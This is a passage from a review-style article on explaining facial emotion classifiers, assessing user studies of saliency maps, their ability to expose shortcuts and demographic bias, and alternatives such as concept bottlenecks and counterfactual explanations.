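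In that last task, people had to change the input themselves, so it tests whether they know which changes would alter the output. The explanations were accurate by design, because the rules used the action units. But they were not saliency maps, and the video told players directly which expressions worked. The study shows that people can learn to operate an expression classifier if someone explains its rules. A heatmap of one face gives them much less information.

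The sizes of these effects are uncertain because each group had only ten people. The tests for hints and collisions also seem to treat each group's 90 games as independent, although the same ten people played them, which makes the results look more certain than they are. The analysis of the one-minute task counted each person once. Explanations did not significantly improve scores in the main game (p = .13), perhaps because avoiding enemies took extra moves.

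Unlike in the larger study, players with explanations reported more trust in the system (p = .014). They had also received about four times as many hints, so they may have trusted it more because it was more useful to them. They seem to have triggered the hints on purpose. Scowling to get a hint shows that a player understands the classifier well, but the scowl is then no longer evidence that she is annoyed.

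### Confident explanations without maps

An earlier study from Augsburg University, *Unraveling ML Models of Emotion With NOVA* (Heimerl, Weitz and colleagues, 2022), asked people to explain a classifier in their own words. It gave 53 people, most with no experience of machine learning, 254 photographs that a network had sorted into five expressions. They had five minutes to find as many wrong labels as they could and another five to find correct ones. One group saw only the labels. The other groups also saw the network's confidence in each label, a LIME picture, or both.

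Afterwards, people described why they thought the network had been right or wrong. They were fairly sure of their descriptions, with average ratings of 5.09 out of 7 for the correct labels and 5.03 for the wrong ones, and the four groups did not differ significantly (p = .806). Even those who had seen only labels were confident, and they mostly gave the reasons they would have used themselves, such as raised corners of the mouth. One wrote that a label "corresponded to my own opinion". People who saw only the network's confidence values gave much the same reasons.

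People who saw LIME pictures referred to the highlighted areas more often than other participants, and only they noticed that the network had used the background for one correctly labelled happy face. Heimerl and colleagues conclude that LIME helped people form more accurate ideas of the network. This is some evidence for saliency maps, but many of the same people also gave reasons that the pictures could not have shown, such as the photograph's sharpness or exposure. Nobody had to predict an output, so the study cannot show whether their better descriptions would have led to better predictions.

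In a combined test of questionnaire scores for trust, workload and confidence in using the software, the groups did not differ significantly (p = .293). But with about 13 people per group, the test would probably have detected only a large difference.

ter Burg and Kaya (2022), in *Comparing Approaches for Explaining DNN-Based Facial Expression Classifications*, asked people which explanations they preferred. They trained one network on 40 facial measurements, such as the distance from the eye to the eyebrow, and used SHAP to explain its outputs in pictures and words. A second network, a CNN, worked from the photographs and came with the more usual kind of explanation. People found the explanations based on measurements more understandable and preferred them (both p = .031). They did not trust one network significantly more than the other, and were not significantly more willing to follow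 its advice (both p = .364).

These answers are about preference, and they compare two networks as well as two kinds of explanation. A network that takes in the width of the mouth is easier to describe than one that takes in thousands of pixels. Ter Burg and Kaya's survey included the statement that the explanations "help me understand how the model works", but Heimerl and colleagues' participants felt they could explain their network even without seeing an explanation.

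### Whether more accurate maps lead to better predictions

If people learn little from saliency maps, it may be because the maps are too inaccurate. An experiment with real classifiers can't easily test this, because nobody knows exactly how accurate each map is. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, avoided the problem by simulating both the classifier and its explanations. They showed 200 people wavy curves, each with a small peak or dip added at a random place. An added peak made the curve class A, and an added dip made it class B. The curves had many other peaks and dips of similar size, so people needed a heatmap to find the added one.

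For one group, the heatmap covered the right stretch of the curve. For the other three, the researchers shifted it sideways so that it covered only 85%, 70% or 55% of that stretch. People practised on 20 curves, learning the correct class after each prediction, and then predicted 20 more without feedback. Random guessing would get half of them right.

| Overlap with the right stretch | People | Average correct predictions | People who could name the rule |
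|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

Predictions were clearly worse when accuracy was 70% or 55% than when it was 100%. Baer and colleagues could also rule out that predictions got worse by another ten percentage points or more between 70% and 55% accuracy. The emotion study lacked this kind of test. They could not tell whether predictions were worse at 85% accuracy than at 100%.

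Even a perfectly placed heatmap was not enough for most people to predict the classifier reliably. In the 100% group, 23 of the 51 people predicted at least 16 of the 20 curves correctly, while many of the rest did little better than guessing. The heatmap showed them where to look, but they still had to work out that the classification depended on peaks and dips. Heatmaps of faces also mark a region without showing what about it matters, and viewers tend to supply that from their own ideas about expressions.

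The experiment also shows a weakness of forward simulation. Of the 23 people who predicted well with perfect heatmaps, only 12 could name the rule. Nine named a wrong one and two named none. Some of these 11 may have understood the rule without being able to put it into words, but others may have learned a trick that worked without knowing what the classifier did. A high prediction score therefore isn't proof of understanding, but it is better evidence than a feeling of confidence. In the 55% group, where predictions were close to guessing, 37% of people still agreed that they understood how the AI worked.

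Every group saw a heatmap, so Baer and colleagues could not tell whether a badly placed heatmap is worse than no heatmap. The task was also deliberately unfamiliar. With a face, people can rely on their own reading of the expression, which could make an inaccurate map less harmful or harder to notice.

#### When the scores and the users disagree

Among real saliency methods, the one with the best technical scores may not be the one that helps people most. *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) compared Grad-CAM, LIME and Guided Backpropagation in an online study of 166 graduates in information and communication technology. The classifier sorted photographs of objects. In each of 12 rounds, people saw three photographs of one kind of object with their saliency maps, estimated how often the classifier got that kind right, and predicted which of six more photographs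 it would classify correctly.

Guided Backpropagation, whose maps barely changed when Adebayo and colleagues scrambled a network's weights, scored best on four of seven technical measures, including the deletion score. People did best with Grad-CAM. Their accuracy estimates were off by 18 percentage points on average, compared with about 20 for Guided Backpropagation and 21 for LIME. They misjudged 37% of the further photographs, compared with 39% for Guided Backpropagation and 40% for LIME, although only the difference from LIME was significant. Trust and satisfaction did not differ significantly between the three groups.

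Kares and colleagues also checked whether people made better estimates for the kinds of object whose maps scored better. Lower deletion scores, which are better, went with better estimates for Guided Backpropagation and LIME. But for several other measures, such as the insertion score with LIME, better scores went with worse estimates. So a developer cannot use these scores in place of a user study, although two of the seven measures look more promising than the rest.

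Grad-CAM's advantage was small and may have come partly from the display. Its maps lay over a clearly visible photograph, while LIME's photographs were faint and Guided Backpropagation's maps had no photograph behind them, though everyone could see the original above the map. The study also had no group without maps. Misjudging 37% of the photographs is better than the 50% expected from tossing a coin, but people without maps might have done just as well by thinking about which photographs looked difficult.

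### Where maps have helped

There are few studies on emotion, but many more on other kinds of image. Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps, most of them with laypeople and photographs of everyday things. Of the 47 studies that included a comparison without explanations, 26 found a benefit in at least one condition, 33 found no effect in at least one, and 14 found that maps made people do worse. Many studies appear in more than one count. The counts also weight weak and strong findings equally, and only about half of the 68 studies reported statistical tests, so Müller warns against reading much into the percentages.

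The benefit of saliency maps varied by task. Maps helped most consistently when people had to find faults or biases in a classifier. Unsurprisingly, they also helped people identify which part of the picture had affected the output. When people had to predict the classifier's answer, as in Nahulanthran and colleagues' experiment, no study found that maps helped in all conditions. Two studies found no benefit, one found that maps hurt performance, and the others found that the effect depended on the circumstances.

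*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments in which 1,150 people had to predict a classifier's answers. The usefulness of saliency maps varied widely between the three situations tested. According to Müller, the maps helped when the classifier was biased and when it correctly distinguished two very similar kinds of leaf, but not when it kept confusing two similar kinds of fox. Müller suggests that the maps for its right and wrong answers looked almost the same, so people could not use them to learn when it would go wrong.

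Facial expressions are probably more like the foxes than the leaves, since the map for a classifier that confuses "surprise" and "fear" may highlight the same regions whether the classifier is right or wrong. A map can still show that the classifier used the wall behind someone's head, as it did for some of Heimerl and colleagues' participants. Most errors are probably harder to see, and a map of the eyes and mouth gives people no basis for predicting them.

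Maps also help less when people already know where to look. In one of the reviewed studies, by Chu and colleagues (2020), saliency maps did not improve people's estimates of the ages of faces. Müller thinks the hard part was turning wrinkles into a number of years, which a map cannot help with. Maps did help when people used them to learn to tell unfamiliar categories apart and then took a test. Almost everyone has had years of practice with facial expressions, so people have less to learn from an emotion classifier's map.

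Saliency maps have a worse record when people judge the picture with the classifier's help. Müller describes a 2021 study by Nguyen and colleagues in which people decided whether a label fitted a photograph. The maps did not help them with everyday objects or, overall, with dog breeds. The maps made people less accurate on dog photographs altered to fool the classifier, probably because people who did not know the breeds were more inclined to accept the wrong label.

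The journal version of Müller's review (2025) lists the classifier's correctness as a strong influence on how much saliency maps help people, while the choice of saliency method mattered surprisingly little. Maps helped people work out what the classifier was doing mostly when its answer was wrong, but helped them judge the picture itself only when its answer was right. Someone using an emotion classifier to judge a stranger's face is usually doing the second kind of task, and cannot know beforehand whether the label is right.

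## Whether saliency maps expose bias and shortcuts

Researchers give finding faults and biases as a main reason for using saliency maps, and it is also the task in which maps helped people most consistently in Müller's review. A classifier can do well on a test by using a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the label refers to. If the test pictures contain the same shortcut, a map might reveal it even though accuracy figures will not.

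### The tag on the horse photographs

The best-known success comes from *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019). The paper compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs with 20 kinds of object. One was a neural network, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older type of system that summarises small patches of a picture statistically and passes the summary to a linear model. The two found horses about equally well, with average precision of 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the older system.

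Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) maps of the neural network highlighted the horse and rider, while those of the Fisher vector classifier often highlighted the lower left corner of the picture, where some photographs had a copyright tag. About a fifth of the horse photographs had one, and nobody had noticed this when the collection became a benchmark.

Lapuschkin and colleagues then edited the pictures. When they removed the tag from a horse photograph, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the network's output hardly changed. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car on a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier classified it as a horse. The edits are strong evidence by themselves, but without the maps the researchers might never have thought to edit that corner.

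The maps worked well here because the copyright tag was separate from the horse in the image. It was clear which of the two a map highlighted, and the researchers could remove the tag without altering the horse. The tag also obviously had nothing to do with horses.

Ribeiro and colleagues had a similar success with a classifier they had deliberately trained on wolves in snow and huskies without snow. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) recounts that people trusted this classifier less after seeing explanations of its predictions, but calls the scenario very simple and the bias obvious. The snow was also outside the animal, so an explanation could highlight one without the other.

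### Shortcuts inside the face

Emotion classifiers usually receive tightly cropped faces, so most of their possible shortcuts are on the face. Age, skin tone, make-up and expression all affect the same pixels, so a saliency map can highlight the mouth whether the network relies on lipstick or on the shape of the lips.

In *FaceX*, Sarridis, Koutlis and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier to use lipstick as a shortcut for gender, then drew Grad-CAM maps for six randomly chosen faces. The maps did not consistently highlight the mouth, and a viewer who noticed the mouth would still have had to guess that lipstick was the reason.

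Other biases come from gaps in the training data. A network that has seen dark-skinned people only from the front may fail when one turns her head, but no part of her photograph shows what was missing from the training data. Rodrigues, Ehinger and colleagues (2025), in *Do explanations expose bias?*, tested whether saliency maps reveal this kind of bias in networks that identify people rather than their expressions. They trained a fair model on a balanced set of synthetic faces. For one biased model, all the dark-skinned training faces were frontal, and for another, all the light-skinned ones were.

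Forty people each made 32 comparisons between LRP maps from these models. When the fair model was compared with the one with only frontal dark-skinned faces, people chose the fair model 52.8% of the time, which is close to chance (p = .36). When it was compared with the model with only frontal light-skinned faces, they chose the biased model 58.1% of the time, which is worse than chance (p = .005). Their confidence varied between conditions but was not consistently related to which model was fair.

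The preference for the biased model is less certain than its p-value suggests. Both p-values are consistent with treating about 300 choices per pairing as independent, although each person made several. With 300 choices, the margin of error around 52.8% is about six percentage points, so the maps may have helped slightly, but a developer looking for bias would need a much larger benefit. The participants were not experts, and people trained to read LRP maps might do better.

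People can notice bias if they understand an explanation. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) compared five explanation tools, including LIME and SHAP, by showing non-experts visualisations of biased models. The better people understood a model, the less they trusted it, largely because they perceived more bias. People who are shown a saliency map of a face may not understand the model well enough to notice its bias.

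### When nobody knows what to look for

A developer who already suspects that a network relies on a copyright tag can check whether the saliency map highlights it. A shortcut nobody has thought of is harder to find. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) studied this problem in networks trained on hand and knee X-rays and dog photographs. The researchers added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class, so that the network could use it as a shortcut.

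To check that a network really used the shortcut, they added it to new pictures and counted how often the answer changed to the linked class:

$$S = P\big(f(x + c) = j \mid f(x) \neq j\big)$$

Here $f(x)$ is the network's label for picture $x$, $c$ is the added feature and $j$ is the linked class. This is the sports car experiment repeated over many pictures. Networks with a score above 0.85 counted as faulty, and those below 0.1 for every class and feature counted as normal.

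Adebayo and colleagues then measured the similarity between maps, on a scale where 1 means identical. On hand X-rays with the tag, the faulty network's plain gradient maps had a similarity of 0.65 to an ideal map that marks only the tag. The normal network's maps scored 0.56, although it did not use the tag. A developer who saw the tag highlighted could therefore easily conclude, wrongly, that a normal network relied on it. None of the four attribution methods reliably revealed that a network depended on the blurred background, which has no distinct shape to highlight.

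On pictures without the tag, the maps of the faulty and normal networks had a similarity of 0.37. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that such maps would not alert a developer to the fault. The maps did differ, since 0.37 is only weak similarity by their own rule of thumb. But a developer usually has no normal copy of the network for comparison, and two normal networks might differ just as much. In contrast, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, using another measure, that some explanations may detect unknown shortcuts.

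The same researchers asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, how likely they were to recommend a dog breed classifier. Some had been warned about possible shortcuts. The table gives the median ratings, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), for people who saw SmoothGrad maps and people who saw only the predictions.

| Classifier | No warning, no map | No warning, map | Warning, no map | Warning, map |
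|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Faulty | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |

The maps seem to have had some effect, since the median rating of the faulty classifier was 3 with them and 4 without. But 3 is the middle of the scale, so people were less enthusiastic about the classifier but did not reject it. The warning did not lower the rating any further. The only group to give the faulty classifier a median rating of 2 had received the warning and saw scores for predefined concepts instead of a map.

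Adebayo and colleagues recommend using attribution to confirm a visible shortcut that the developer already suspects. The developer should use pictures that contain the shortcut and draw the map for the class linked to it. A normal network's map can also highlight the same feature, so the developer should then edit the pictures too.

Müller reports that people tend to assume an AI system is correct when its map highlights informative areas, and that they do not always notice when it has used a forbidden feature such as an image caption. Wrong conclusions are even more likely with faces, because the eyes and mouth are informative on almost every face and a biased emotion classifier can easily highlight them.

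### Skin tone and age in emotion classifiers

*Uncovering the Bias in Facial Expressions* (2020) examines networks that detect action units. It considers separately whether unbalanced training data affect a network's performance and whether the bias is visible in explanations. Two studies from 2025 show why researchers should keep these questions separate.

#### Skin tone

*TrustSkin* (Cabanas, Pedro and Mery, 2025) tested a small network on AffectNet faces grouped by measured skin colour. The network identified the emotion correctly about 40% of the time. Only 52 of the 2,864 test faces were in the dark-skinned group, an average of six or seven per emotion, so one more correct answer would raise the group's result for an emotion by about 15 percentage points.

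Their preferred way of grouping the faces produced a gap of 0.106 in recall, the share of faces with a given emotion that the network labels correctly. But averaging the published figures over the eight emotions gives a recall of about 0.41 for light skin, 0.39 for medium and 0.50 for dark. On average, the network did best on dark-skinned faces, although the results varied widely by emotion: it recognised all of their neutral expressions but only 20% of their surprised ones. The figures clearly show that AffectNet has very few dark-skinned faces, but they are too uncertain to show which group the network treats worst.

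The study also presents Grad-CAM maps of a few sample faces from each group, covering both correct and incorrect answers. In all three groups, the heat was on specific features when the answer was correct and more scattered or in less expected places when it was wrong. The map of a correctly labelled frightened face in the dark-skinned group, for example, highlighted the eyes. Cabanas and colleagues acknowledge that Grad-CAM is coarse and may not capture how the network decides. Yet they conclude that the network's attention was focused for light and medium skin but "more diffuse or misaligned for Dark tones".

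Their own examples do not support this conclusion, because the maps differed mainly between right and wrong answers. The samples also showed different emotions, so skin tone was not the only difference. Even a consistent difference between groups could come from the explanation method. Huber, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Are Explainability Tools Gender Biased?*, found gender differences in the quality of explanations for networks that detect attempts to fool face recognition.

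#### Age

The evidence on age is stronger. Gaya-Morey, Sanchez-Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the gap in FER*, trained three kinds of network on 257,168 AffectNet pictures, using another network to estimate people's ages. They tested them on posed faces of children, adults under 60 and people aged 60 or over. To reduce the age bias, they gave more weight in training to rare combinations of age group and expression. For a training picture with expression $s$ in age group $a$, the weight is:

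$$w_{s,a} = \frac{N_{\min}}{N_{s,a}}$$

Here $N_{s,a}$ is the number of training pictures with that combination, and $N_{\min}$ is the number for the rarest combination. The table gives the average F1 scores of the network that improved most for older people.

| Training | Children | Adults | Older people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.781 | 0.845 | 0.753 |
| Weighted by age and expression | 0.770 | 0.852 | 0.814 |

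The gap between adults and older people fell from 0.092 to 0.038. All the older faces came from one collection, while the adults came from five, so part of the original gap may reflect differences between collections. Those differences do not explain the improvement, because both versions of the network were tested on the same pictures. The error counts show that the ordinary network often classified older people's neutral faces as angry or sad.

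Gaya-Morey and colleagues averaged gradient maps for each expression and age group to find out why. The maps showed "relatively little variation across age groups", although accuracy varied considerably. The maps for "neutral", "sadness" and "anger" all highlighted the forehead, eyes and corners of the lips, and the researchers suggest this overlap may underlie the confusion. But the maps overlapped in every age group, so this cannot by itself explain why the problem was worst for older people.

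Gaya-Morey and colleagues also think that changes in the highlighted regions were key to the improvement, but their results for neutral faces suggest otherwise. Recognition of older people's neutral faces improved most after the weighted training, yet the maps for "neutral" stayed largely the same. The network may have learned to use the same regions differently, which a map of locations cannot show.

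The maps did help the researchers form hypotheses. Those for "disgust" highlighted the nose and mouth, where older people have more wrinkles and folds, so the network may have labelled older people's sad faces as "disgust" because of these features. This hypothesis is reasonable, and researchers could test it by adding wrinkles to pictures of younger sad faces and checking whether the label changes to "disgust". But the accuracy figures alone were enough to identify the disadvantaged group and to show that the new training helped.

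### Measuring heat over many faces

One reply to these doubts is to measure the maps instead of judging a few by eye. Sarridis and colleagues divide each picture into 19 regions, such as hair, skin, lips and earrings, and calculate the average heat in each:

$$\mathrm{IoR}_r = \frac{1}{N_r}\sum_i \frac{\sum_{h,w} G_i(h,w)\,M_{i,r}(h,w)}{\sum_{h,w} M_{i,r}(h,w)}$$

Here $G_i$ is the Grad-CAM map of picture $i$, $M_{i,r}$ is 1 inside region $r$ and 0 elsewhere, and $N_r$ is the number of pictures that contain the region. FaceX colours a drawing of a standard face according to the results. *Canonical Saliency Maps* (John, Balasubramanian and Jawahar, 2021) had already used a standard face to summarise what a network focuses on. FaceX adds small patches cut from the pictures where the Grad-CAM values were highest, to suggest what in the region mattered.

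To test the method, Sarridis and colleagues trained gender and age classifiers on pictures in which one other attribute, such as lipstick or glasses, matched the correct answer 99% of the time. Over 12 tests, the method ranked the region containing the shortcut 2.25 on average, compared with about tenth for a random ranking. It did worst when glasses were the shortcut for gender, ranking the glasses sixth, behind regions such as the eyes, eyebrows and nose. Grad-CAM's coarse grid may have spread the highlighting to these neighbouring regions, or the classifier may not have relied on the glasses. The researchers acknowledge that training on a shortcut does not guarantee that a network uses it.

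FaceX is more informative for comparing classifiers. The lips ranked first for a gender classifier trained on celebrity photographs, in which lipstick is strongly linked to being female, but only 13th for one trained on a more balanced collection. The patches can also give viewers more information than a red area on the map, though viewers still have to interpret them. When the researchers linked gender to race, the map highlighted the skin, which covers much of any face, while the patches mostly showed dark skin.

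In *Investigating the Relationship Between Debiasing and Artifact Removal Using Saliency Maps*, Sztukiewicz, Stępka and colleagues (2025) took a similar measurement from a smile classifier they had trained on pictures in which neckties were linked to smiling or not smiling. They calculated the share of the map's relevance inside a rectangle around the tie. Several methods that made the error rates more equal for people with and without ties also reduced this share.

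Another method changed only the score at which the classifier labels a face "smiling". This left the network untouched, so the maps stayed the same. A developer who looked only at the heat on the tie would not know whether the change had made the labels fairer. A necktie is also an easy case, like the horse tag, because it is outside the face.

#### Heat on a watermark the network never learned

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, raise a more serious problem for measurements inside known regions. They trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs and put a translucent watermark on some of the pictures. In the first version of the training data, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had the watermark, so it was a useful shortcut. In the second, half of the dogs and half of the cats had it, and in the third, no pictures did.

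Changing the test data showed, without any saliency map, that the networks trained with the shortcut used it. They gave a random dog picture a higher "dog" score than a random cat picture 92% of the time when the test data had the same shortcut, but only 79% of the time when the watermark was equally common on both animals.

Clark and colleagues then compared the average heat on the watermark with the average heat on the whole picture, using five attribution methods. All five highlighted the watermark even for networks that had never seen one in training. The presence of a watermark in the picture explained more than 45% of the variation in this measure, but whether the watermark had been a shortcut in training explained at most 3%. The maps also resembled the output of an edge detector, as some had in the randomisation tests.

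This does not overturn the horse result, which Lapuschkin and colleagues confirmed by editing the pictures. Their neural network's map did not highlight the tag, so maps do not highlight every watermark. Clark and colleagues ignored the sign of the attributions, and signed maps might distinguish the networks better. An effect of 3% would be easy to miss in a single map but could become visible in averages over thousands of pictures, which may be why comparing two classifiers on the same pictures can still work.

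#### Looking for unknown patterns

Someone has to suspect a tie or a watermark before measuring the heat on it. Lapuschkin and colleagues developed SpRAy, a method that doesn't require a prior suspicion. It computes maps for a set of pictures and groups similar maps, so that a person can inspect a few groups instead of thousands of maps. For the Fisher vector classifier's horse pictures, it found four groups. One highlighted horses and riders, one highlighted hurdles and other riding equipment, and two highlighted the tag, one in upright photographs and the other in wide ones.

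SpRAy also revealed a shortcut in the neural network that the researchers had missed when they inspected maps for all 20 kinds of object by eye. Software had padded the pictures to make them square, and for aeroplanes the padding usually continued the plain blue sky. The network used this padding to recognise aeroplanes, and changing it strongly affected the output. This is good evidence against the claim that maps cannot reveal unknown shortcuts, although it required a whole dataset of maps and another edit to the pictures to confirm the result.

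Someone still has to judge each group of maps. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) points out that unusual behaviour can be valid but rarely needed, so experts often have to check whether it is a fault. Grouping maps would probably reveal that an emotion classifier relies on a hat or a strip of background, but it would be less likely to separate reliance on lipstick from reliance on lip shape. To tell those apart, a developer could change the lip colour in a few hundred test pictures and count how many of the classifier's labels change.

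## Whether other kinds of explanation do better

A saliency map cannot separate lip colour from lip shape, because both are in the same place. Opposite movements can also share a place. *Interpretable Concept-based Deep Learning Framework for Multimodal Human Behavior Modeling* (Li and Mahmoud, 2025) gives the example of AU12, which pulls the lip corners up, and AU15, which pulls them down. A map that marks the corner of the mouth could result from either movement. An explanation could avoid this ambiguity by naming the movement, showing a changed version of the input, drawing the expression or describing it in a sentence.

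### Classifiers that name action units first

A concept bottleneck is a classifier in two parts. The first part, $g$, turns the picture $x$ into scores for concepts that people have chosen in advance, such as action units. The second part, $f$, turns those scores into a label:

$$\hat c = g(x), \qquad \hat y = f(\hat c)$$

In a bottleneck, the label has to be calculated from the concept scores, and the list of those scores is the explanation, such as "AU6 present, AU12 present, everything else absent". If $f$ is a simple linear model, the user can also see how much each action unit adds to the score for "happy". A user who thinks the classifier has misread the lips can set AU12 to zero and see which label comes out. By contrast, in Nahulanthran and colleagues' study, action units in words helped people predict the classifier's output, but a second network produced the action units and the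 classifier did not depend on them.

Developers can train the two parts separately or together. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, give the objective for training them together:

$$\lambda\, L_c\big(g(x), c\big) + L_y\big(f(g(x)), y\big)$$

$L_c$ is the penalty for wrong concepts, $L_y$ is the penalty for wrong labels, and $\lambda$ is the weight on $L_c$. If $\lambda$ is zero, the unit named AU12 can encode anything.

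Li and Mahmoud built a more elaborate version for expressions. Their network estimates 18 action units, gaze direction and head position, and produces a small map for each one. A single layer then calculates the label. The table compares the network's accuracy with that of other models on two collections of web photographs.

| Model | RAF-DB | AffectNet, 8 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Small network that receives only measurements such as action units | 67.0% | 37.1% |
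| Transformer explained with attention maps | 91.0% | 61.2% |
| S2D, a transformer without explanations | 92.6% | 63.8% |
| Li and Mahmoud's concept model | 94.4% | 65.6% |

Here the readable model did not require giving up accuracy, as developers often assume it must. But the first row of the table is a reason for caution. Action units alone give 67% on RAF-DB, so it is not obvious how a model that decides by action units reaches 94%. Some of the gain may come from detecting the movements better, and some from gaze and head position. The rest could come from information unrelated to the names on the list.

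During training, Li and Mahmoud penalised each small map for differing from a region that software had marked around the facial landmarks. As with any map trained to look right, its position is therefore not independent evidence of what the network uses. For datasets without action unit labels, a program named OpenFace supplied them, so "AU12 present" means roughly that OpenFace would detect AU12.

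#### Information the names do not mention

Researchers call this problem leakage. Suppose a bottleneck gives AU12 a score of 0.95 on smiles photographed in a studio and 0.85 on smiles photographed outdoors. A user reads both as "lip corners raised". If most of the studio faces in the training data were labeled "happy", the second part of the network can learn to treat the two scores differently. The lighting then affects the predicted label, but the user sees only a score for raised lip corners.

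Parisini and colleagues define leakage with mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. A concept leaks information about the label if

$$I(\hat c_i; y) > I(c_i; y)$$

that is, if the network's score for the concept reveals more about the label than the true presence of the concept does. A score can also leak information about other concepts, so that the number for AU12 partly encodes the brows.

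Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed that concept scores can easily carry information beyond the concepts they name. They trained a network to give each handwritten digit two scores, one for "is a 4" and one for "is a 5", using a collection with every 4 and 5 removed. Both concepts were false for every picture, so they could not help anyone decide whether a digit was odd or even. A second network that received only the two scores still got this right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The scores reflected how closely each digit resembled a 4 or a 5, which partly revealed whether it was odd or even. The first network had never been trained to tell odd from even, so training the two networks separately did not prevent the leak.

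Leakage gets worse if the list of concepts is incomplete. In another experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues made a label that depended on three concepts and gave the bottleneck only two of them. A model given the true values of those two could reach an AUC (the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one) of 0.875. The bottleneck reached 0.999, so information about the third concept must have leaked through the other two. An expression classifier with no concept for AU20, the lip stretcher, might use leaked information about it in the same way to separate fear from surprise.

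The obvious remedy for leakage is to round every score to 0 or 1 before the second part receives it. Parisini and colleagues regard bottlenecks of this kind as free of leakage if developers also train the two parts separately. Mahinpei and colleagues are less sure, because they found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts could describe a picture quite well. Rounding the scores of 18 action units still leaves 262,144 possible combinations. Rounding can also reduce accuracy. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) points out that the drop can be substantial when the label has to depend on the named concepts alone.

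Li and Mahmoud's model doesn't round. It represents each concept with a whole vector of numbers, mixed from one vector for "present" and another for "absent":

$$\hat c_i = p_i\,\hat c_i^{+} + (1-p_i)\,\hat c_i^{-}$$

The network calculates both vectors afresh for every face, so they can carry much more information than whether a movement is present. Parisini and colleagues found that concept models built on such vectors leak by design, and that much of their accuracy comes from this leakage. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) also reports that these models may be harder to interpret than ordinary bottlenecks. Neither study tested Li and Mahmoud's network, but its jump from 67% to 94% is consistent with leakage.

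On RAF-DB, Li and Mahmoud measured an 82.4% match between the concepts and their labels, compared with 66.1% for a network trained without concept labels. However, a concept score can match its label and still carry other information. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) makes this point about accurate concepts in general.

*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses a better test, which retrains a model after shuffling the concept labels among the pictures, so that a label such as "AU12" no longer means anything. A model that decides by its concepts should then do no better than guessing. The paper's new design passed, while a popular type that needs no human concept labels leaked strongly. The test would be straightforward to run on an expression classifier.

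#### Concept activation vectors

Developers can also look for concepts in a network that they have already trained. To find out whether lowered brows matter to a classifier, they collect pictures of faces with lowered brows and a random set of other pictures, run both through the network and record the activity in one of its layers. They then fit a linear boundary between the two sets. The direction at right angles to that boundary is the concept activation vector, $v$. The classifier's sensitivity to the concept on a given face is the slope of the score along this direction:

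$$S_c(x) = \nabla z_c\big(a(x)\big)\cdot v$$

Here $a(x)$ is the layer's activity and $z_c$ is the score for label $c$. In a layer with two units, if the slope is $(0.4, -0.1)$ and the vector is $(0.6, 0.8)$, the sensitivity is $0.24 - 0.08 = 0.16$, so moving the activity slightly towards "lowered brows" would raise the score for "angry". Developers usually report the share of "angry" faces for which this number is positive.

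A concept vector answers a question about a property, not just a location. The most sceptical group in Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues' study of dog breed classifiers had seen this kind of explanation, but they had also received a warning, and someone had to think of the concept first. The vector also depends on the example pictures. If most of the faces with lowered brows belong to bearded men, it may point towards beards. A direction can also exist inside the network but have little effect on its decisions. For this reason, *Faithful Action-unit Causal Reasoning for Counterfactually Faithful Emotion Explanations* calls the method correlational and contrasts it with measuring the effect of changing the concept itself.

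Such methods were rare in the emotion recognition papers that Johnson and colleagues reviewed.

### The same sentence in another emotion

A counterfactual explanation is a changed version of the input that would have led to a different output. Ideally, it changes as little as possible:

$$x^{*} = \arg\min_{x'} d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') = \gamma$$

Here $d$ measures the size of the change and $\gamma$ is the other label. A counterfactual can distinguish the two surprise classifiers that had identical maps. Closing the mouth is enough to change the label if the classifier requires both an open mouth and raised brows, but if it requires at least one of them, the counterfactual has to close the mouth and lower the brows.

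But one counterfactual shows only one way to change the answer. The classifier that needs both features would also change its answer if the brows came down and the mouth stayed open. The new face is also usually drawn by another network. If that network has learned that closed mouths go with relaxed cheeks, it will alter both, and the viewer can't tell which change affected the classifier's answer. The edits that linked red cheeks to smiling became much more convincing once researchers had tried red make-up on a real face.

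Zhang and Lim tested counterfactuals with users, for voices rather than faces. They first trained a network to generate them, for example by turning a happy recording into a sad one with the same words and speaker. The results were too poor to use. The classifier identified the intended emotion in only 30.7% of the generated voices, compared with 12.5% for guessing. So they instead played people real recordings of the same actor reading the same sentence with a different emotion.

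Some participants also saw named cues. These were six properties of the voice, such as shrillness, loudness and speaking rate, and the screen showed whether each was higher, lower or similar in the comparison clip. The saliency explanation was a coloured bar over the words. To bring out what set one emotion apart from another, Zhang and Lim reduced the score of any moment that mattered to both:

$$s^{y}\odot(1-s^{\gamma})$$

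A moment that scored 0.8 for "happy" and 0.75 for "sad" would drop to 0.2.

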